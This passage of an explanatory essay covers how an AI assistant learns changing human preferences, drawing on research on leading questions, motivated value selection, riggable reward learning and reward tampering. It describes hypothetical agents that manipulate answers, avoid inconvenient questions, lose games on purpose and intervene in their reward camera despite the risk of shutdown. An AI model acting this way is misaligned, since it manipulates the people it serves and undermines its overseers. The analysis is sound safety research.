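Some changes follow a pattern. Suppose the woman alternates between weeks of early shifts, when she drinks coffee, and weeks of late shifts, when she drinks tea. A robot that treated these changes as random would estimate h at about 1/7, so an answer would be worth at most 1.75. With 2 deducted for each question, the robot would never ask, and it would be right only half the time.

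A robot that considered a two-week cycle would have only 14 possible starting days to choose from, and four well-timed questions are enough to find the right one. Asking them lowers its reward by 8 in total, which it makes up in about 16 days of correct drinks, and it needs no more questions while her rota stays the same. Her preference changes equally often under both models, but the best policy is to ask four times under the two-week cycle and never under the other model.

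A person can also choose differently because her situation has changed, even though what she cares about has not. Suppose the woman always drinks regular coffee, then one evening asks for decaf because she has an early train the next morning. A robot that recorded only her drinks would count this as a change in her preferences and trust what it had learned before less. If it had learned that she likes coffee but wants to sleep well, the request would fit what it already knew.

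The robot may still need to ask her something new, for instance when a doctor prescribes a medicine that doesn't mix with caffeine. This question is valuable because the robot faces a new decision, and her earlier answers are still accurate. If her preferences had changed, the robot would have to ask the old questions again. A robot that mistakes a new situation for a change in preferences will waste her time with repeated questions, and one that mistakes a change in preferences for a new situation will rely on outdated answers.

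### Which preferences should count

The robot has been trying to serve whatever the woman wants that day, which is sensible for drinks, but some changes of mind are harder to deal with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant has learned exactly what she wanted before and what she wants now, it may not be able to tell which to follow.

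Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by letting the reward function change over time. At each step the person has a "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function for scoring what happens. The next θ can depend on the current one, the state of the world and the AI's action. Because θ includes beliefs, it changes even when the person only learns a new fact.

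If one course of action is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, the AI can follow it without choosing between them. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide whether to use the person's present, earlier or later standards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that decision.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
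|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, those the person has then | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores everything the person objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in preferences the person has outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
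| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present step, with no regard for later steps | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward some influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide what is correct |
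| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could have, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The value of experiments depends on which of the woman's preferences counts. Suppose h is 0.01 and each question carries a penalty of 0.5. If her preference at each moment counts, the robot should ask about every 10 days. If only her initial preference counts, one reliable answer on the first day is enough. If only her final preference counts, early questions are nearly useless, because even 100 days before the end a reliable answer predicts that preference only 57% of the time. By the time the robot can predict it well, few days are left to use the answer.

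Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice implicitly when they use common training methods. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come close to using real-time reward. The usual form of RLHF for chatbots may be close to using final reward, since people judge a response after reading it.

Real-time reward can go badly wrong, even though it sounds the most natural of the eight. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first is worth −100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at 100. An AI that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will therefore convert him. Serving a person's initial preferences can also do harm. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being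 a poet but would hate the life once he was one. An AI that served only his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues used no data from real people, and they assumed that the AI already knew every possible θ and how one leads to another, which real assistants would also have to learn. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used Carroll and colleagues' framework to introduce the problem of preference change in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

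An assistant could ask Alice in advance how it should treat a later change of mind. She might tell it to wait a day before helping her break her diet, or to refuse to help only while she is ill. Carroll and colleagues suggest it might be useful to include such preferences about how one's own preferences should change, but their model can't directly represent them.

### How stable people's answers are

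How often an assistant should ask depends on how quickly people change. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and backgrounds, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, they gave the same answer 81% of the time.

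When people answer about a fifth of questions differently two weeks later, the cause may be changed preferences, noise in their answers, or both. Suppose every question has two possible answers and people repeat themselves 80% of the time. Drift alone could explain this if preferences flipped with probability 0.018 a day, but so could noise alone if preferences never changed and each answer matched the person's preference 89% of the time.

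If people's answers change because their preferences drift, a robot with a penalty of 0.5 per question should ask about once a week for as long as it works. If the answers change because of noise, it should ask several times at the start and then stop. The robot can tell drift from noise by varying the time between repeated questions. Noise produces as much disagreement after an hour as after a year, as long as people don't remember their earlier answers. Drift produces almost none after an hour, but after two years the second answer would predict the first no better than a coin toss.

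Park and colleagues think that few of these attitudes should really change in two weeks. A 2026 revision of their paper compares the results with an earlier analysis of survey panels that questioned the same people at two-year intervals. On 108 of the 131 shared questions, people's consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability estimated from the panels. The questions that were least reliable in the panels also tended to get the least consistent answers over two weeks. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from questions that people find hard to answer the same way twice, and some from real change. But the two studies measured stability differently, so the comparison doesn't show how fast attitudes change. Many survey questions also concern people's backgrounds, which change more slowly than what they want from an assistant.

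### What a longer interview adds

Park and colleagues also gave each interview transcript to a language model and told it to answer the survey as that person would. In the 2024 version, the model matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own earlier answers. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 minutes of interview, this fell only to 79%. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%.

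The revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and left out survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The model gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time with the full interview and 67.1% with a fifth of it. With only demographic details, it matched about 61% of the time in a sample of 200 participants. So a fifth of the interview added about 6 percentage points over demographics, and the other four-fifths added 2.3.

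These are clear diminishing returns, but they don't prove that a 24-minute interview would work as well. Deleting parts of a transcript at random leaves pieces from all over a two-hour conversation, including answers to follow-up questions based on the person's earlier answers. A real 24-minute interview might never reach those topics.

The returns also depended on the kind of data the model had. Adding people's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about 3 points over the full interview alone, a larger gain than the last 96 minutes of the interview produced. According to the revision, the interviews contained the answers to only about one in ten survey questions, but the model could infer answers to about four in ten from them. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An assistant that can make such inferences can apply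 what it knows to new situations without asking about each one.

Neither interviews nor surveys measurably helped the model predict what people did with real money, although the two-hour interviews had helped it a good deal in predicting what people would say. The participants played five games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. When they played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's predictions were off by 0.28 with the full interview and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone was also off by 0.28.

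## Questions that change what people want or say

In the example so far, the woman might answer wrongly or change her mind, but not because of anything the household robot asked. In practice, questions can influence people's answers, and sometimes what they want. If an agent judges its success by those answers, a question can look valuable because of the answer it produces, even if the agent learns little from it.

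### A leading question

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want lasagne or sushi for dinner. The robot makes excellent lasagne, worth 10 to her if she wants it, and mediocre sushi, worth 4 if she wants that. A dish she doesn't want is worth 0. If the robot doesn't ask, it should make lasagne, which is worth 5 on average. If it asks "Lasagne or sushi?" and she answers truthfully, dinner is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, so the neutral question adds 2.

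The robot could instead ask, "You'd like my lasagne, wouldn't you?" Everyone who wants lasagne says yes, and so do four in five of the people who want sushi, so the robot hears "yes" 90% of the time. Dinner is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 if we score it by her answer, which is more than the neutral question achieves. But if we score it by what she wanted before the robot spoke, it is worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, which is less than the neutral question achieves.

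The table shows how much each question adds over making the best dish without asking, as the robot becomes surer that she wants sushi. The values are for a robot that always makes the dish she names.

| Chance that she wants sushi | Neutral question | Leading question, scored by her answer | Leading question, scored by her original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 5.3 | −1.9 |
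| 99% | 0.1 | 4.9 | −3.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.8 | −3.2 |

The neutral question loses its value as the robot learns, as most of the experiments on fixed preferences in earlier sections did. The leading question still appears to add 4.8 when the robot has nothing left to learn, so an agent that scores itself this way has a reason to keep asking it forever.

If the question changes only what she says, she gets a dinner she doesn't want. If it changes what she wants, she may enjoy the lasagne. Whether 5.4 or 9.4 is the right score then depends on which of her preferences should count, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues raised.

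### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied agents that learn their values while acting on them. Such an agent can often predict how people will answer, so its current values give it a reason to influence what it learns next. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The agent might ask leading or ambiguous questions, pick people who will give convenient answers, or wait to ask until people are tired. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel that carries their answers.

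He illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. (The example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch.) The agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks, someone will tell it which it should value.

In the first version, the agent mistakenly judges its future actions by its present values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects either to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or to cause three deaths, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. An agent that judged each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, and would ask.

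Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but it updates its values only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5 to it. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some value to make sure it heard "cake".

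Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(C(u)) after action a] = P(C(u))

Here C(u) means that u is the correct set of values. An answer can change the agent's probability for u a lot, but no action may change it in a direction the agent can predict. Ordinary beliefs updated by Bayes' rule meet the same condition. If an agent expects tomorrow's evidence to make it more confident on average, it should be more confident today.

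A robot that takes "yes" at face value violates this condition, because the leading question raises its expected probability of lasagne from 0.5 to 0.9. A robot that allows for the wording satisfies the condition, because "yes" raises its probability of lasagne only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and "no" lowers it to zero, so its expected probability stays at 0.5. It correctly values the leading question at 5.4 and asks the neutral one.

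### When the average stays the same

The condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose the robot must ask its question before the morning's groceries arrive. They are equally likely to suit lasagne or sushi, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 if they suit it and 4 if they don't. The robot asks, "You'd like whatever suits the groceries, wouldn't you?" Again, four in five people who would have preferred the other dish say yes.

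Dinner is worth 9.4 when scored by her answers, but still 5.4 when scored by her original preferences. The robot has made her answer depend on which dish turns out to be easy. Before the groceries arrive, she is still equally likely to name lasagne or sushi, so the average probability of each dish hasn't changed.

Armstrong found this gap with a version of the cake example in which the agent doesn't yet know which option is easy. It expects 1.5 if it hears nothing about its values, but only 1 if a reliable source tells it that the right option is the hard one. So it avoids the source, although cake and death remain equally likely to be right. He therefore strengthened the condition to cover every fact h:

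E[P(C(u) | h) after action a] = P(C(u) | h)

The groceries question fails this test, because if the groceries suit lasagne, the question raises the expected probability of lasagne to 0.9.

An agent that meets the stronger condition, and so judges future actions by its future values, doesn't avoid learning about its values, and seeks to learn about them only to make better decisions. Armstrong noted that designers might want to add a bonus for learning, at least early on, but the agent could then avoid people who might make it less sure of what it had learned. He didn't know how to build an agent that met the stronger condition in general, and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful.

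He also proposed making an agent indifferent to changes in its values by adjusting its score, much as in the indifference method that Carey considered for shutdown. The agent then pursues its old goal until the change and its new one afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the change. This removes its reason to ask leading questions, but also its reason to ask neutral ones. The agent may also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

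### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these ideas into two properties of a learning process. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, on average. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

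P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child only discovers what they both think. If each parent independently has an even chance of saying "banker", the process is influenceable but unriggable, because the choice of parent can change the answer but the child can't predict how. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

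A riggable process can lead to wasteful behaviour. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both careers, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function. For any riggable process, some way of swapping or rescaling the reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

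Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns it if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the groceries, the average doesn't show a change that depends on a fact the agent will learn later.

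Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small simulated grid. The agent could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from its reward. The father stood closer than the mother, but the researchers treated her answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with a "counterfactual" agent, which tried to follow the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her.

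| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | True score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
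| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a question even though the answer gives it no information, because hearing the answer makes banking its official goal. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows the answer will be inconvenient.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own instructions, but they wouldn't be evidence of what the person would have written. The household robot's target could be what the woman would have said if asked a neutral question. Asking a leading question would then give the robot only poor evidence of that answer.

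The target is hard to specify. Designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, and settle much of the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. The robot would also have to estimate an answer it may never hear. If the designers chose a badly worded question as the standard, the robot would faithfully follow the answer to that question.

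### A goal and the signal that reports it

An agent may draw the wrong lesson from people's answers even when none of them are misleading. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent cannot tell from any observation whether its goal is what people want or the signal that reports it.

Cohen describes their central example in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The box is always accurate. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and everything it has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward matches the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward matches whatever number is in front of the camera.

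The agent can separate these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The Decoder explains that the agent will then remember receiving the number on the paper, which contradicts the hypothesis that rewards match the box. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees. The agent has correctly learned where its reward comes from, but this leads it away from what people wanted.

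The value of information can make this experiment worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a day, and a piece of paper reading "1" would earn 1 a day if the camera hypothesis is right. The agent thinks that hypothesis has a 1% chance of being right, and it would lose 0.3 in missed work by running the test. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining day, so the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than 75 days left. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more reason to run this test, as well as more reason to learn about preferences.

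The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them concern learning and experiments:

- The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people can.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal.
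- It can run an experiment that separates the two hypotheses, at a small cost according to both.

The other two concern what such an agent could achieve, including whether it could outwit people who tried to stop it.

The assumption that the test would lose the robot little reward is open to question. If the robot's owner would switch it off for covering its camera, the test could lose it years of reward. Cohen replies that what matters is the test that loses the least reward, and he doubts that people could block every low-loss test available to a very advanced agent. This is plausible for an agent with many ways to act, but it is an unproven judgement about what such an agent could find. He gives a 30% chance that the assumption fails for at least 30% of the very advanced agents built by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem. He says his estimates are deliberately optimistic.

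He also accepts that the assumption is doubtful for agents with a short horizon, since a test uses up a larger share of the time they care about. Agents that have stopped learning can't run the test. But he expects developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning, because they would be more useful.

Other critics reject the idea that an agent trained with rewards would try to maximise reward. They say it might learn to value winning at chess, for example, and know where its rewards come from without caring about them. Cohen agrees that an agent that had only ever seen chessboards would probably treat winning as its goal, but his reply concerns agents that must master unfamiliar tasks. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each new video game has to find out what produces reward and then do more of it, and he argues that it would discover that this strategy works elsewhere too.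 His example shows that such an agent needs to use reward as evidence about the game, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose the reward signal over the task when the two conflict.

An assistance-game robot treats the woman's reply as evidence of what she wants, so it would gain nothing by recording a "yes" and playing it back to itself. But this protection depends on the robot's model of how replies relate to preferences. The central worry in the debate about deference was also that this model might be wrong.

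### Being asked changes what people do

Even an innocent question can change what someone does next, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 published tests that asked people whether they intended or expected to do something. Being asked increased the behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise have done it, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60%.

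*The Question-Behavior Effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) looked only at randomised trials on health-related behaviour. It found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which would raise the rate of a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. The researchers thought even this figure might be too high because of bias in the published research. The effect is probably real but small for most ordinary questions.

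A question that changes behavior can mislead an assistant that learns from what people do. If the assistant asks a woman whether she plans to eat more vegetables and she then eats more, it may conclude that she likes vegetables more than it thought, when its question caused part of the change. It could estimate the size of this effect by choosing at random which weeks to ask, as long as the effect of one question wears off before the next.

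These studies don't measure how far an agent could push people if it searched for the most effective wording. Suppose an ordinary wording of the dinner question leads only 10% of sushi lovers to say lasagne. Dinner is worth 7.3 when scored by people's answers, slightly more than the 7 from a neutral question, but its value by their original preferences falls to 6.8. A robot that tried thousands of wordings and kept the highest-scoring ones would tend to find wordings that influence people much more strongly, even if nobody designed it to manipulate them.

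### Questions that help people decide

A robot would be less helpful if it avoided every question that might change the woman's mind, because people often work out what they want by thinking about a question. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a counterpart to Good's theorem for this kind of reflection.

In their model, a person refines an option by dividing it into more specific versions that she hadn't considered. Suppose the woman values an evening out at 5 and an evening at home at 4. The robot asks whether she would rather see a film or walk by the river. She expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she won't know which until she thinks about it. If she goes out without thinking about it, she is equally likely to do either, so the evening is worth 5 on average. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 8.

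More generally, let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give the two versions after reflection, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities she will then give them. Reflection helps because

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)]

The left side is the expected value of picking the better version, and the right side is the expected value of taking whichever version comes. London and Mohseni prove that refining a person's currently best option has strictly positive expected value under two main conditions. Her present valuation of the option must equal the one she expects to have after reflection, and she must be uncertain about what reflection will reveal. They also assume that deciding to reflect is not itself evidence about her existing options.

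Free information can be worth nothing under Good's theorem, but here the gain from reflection is always above zero because the woman's uncertainty covers every possible outcome, including some that would change her choice. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, so reflection may still not be worth the time it takes. London and Mohseni expect it to help more with new problems than with familiar ones, where earlier thought has found the best options. For example, if a robot asks the woman to reconsider her breakfast every morning, the question will soon not be worth her time.

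Reflection can also reveal that people's interests conflict less than they thought. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and assume that whatever one gains, the other must lose. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind for her pastries. London and Mohseni prove that when both sides refine their values, a game of pure conflict almost always becomes one in which both can gain. A mediator who asks the arborist and the baker what the orange is for changes which division they prefer, but doesn't push them towards a particular answer.

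The condition on her valuations resembles Armstrong's in ruling out changes that are predictable on average. But London and Mohseni's condition uses the woman's own expectations. If the robot knows that its wording will make her favour the film, and she doesn't know this, the robot can steer her and still meet the condition. To rule out leading questions, the robot would have to apply a similar test using its own, better-informed predictions.

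That test shouldn't stop the robot from telling her things she would want to know. If the river path has flooded, the robot can predict that she will choose the film once it tells her. If it already knew that she hates getting wet, her switch doesn't change its estimate of what she cares about, and keeping quiet wouldn't lead to a better outcome by her standards.
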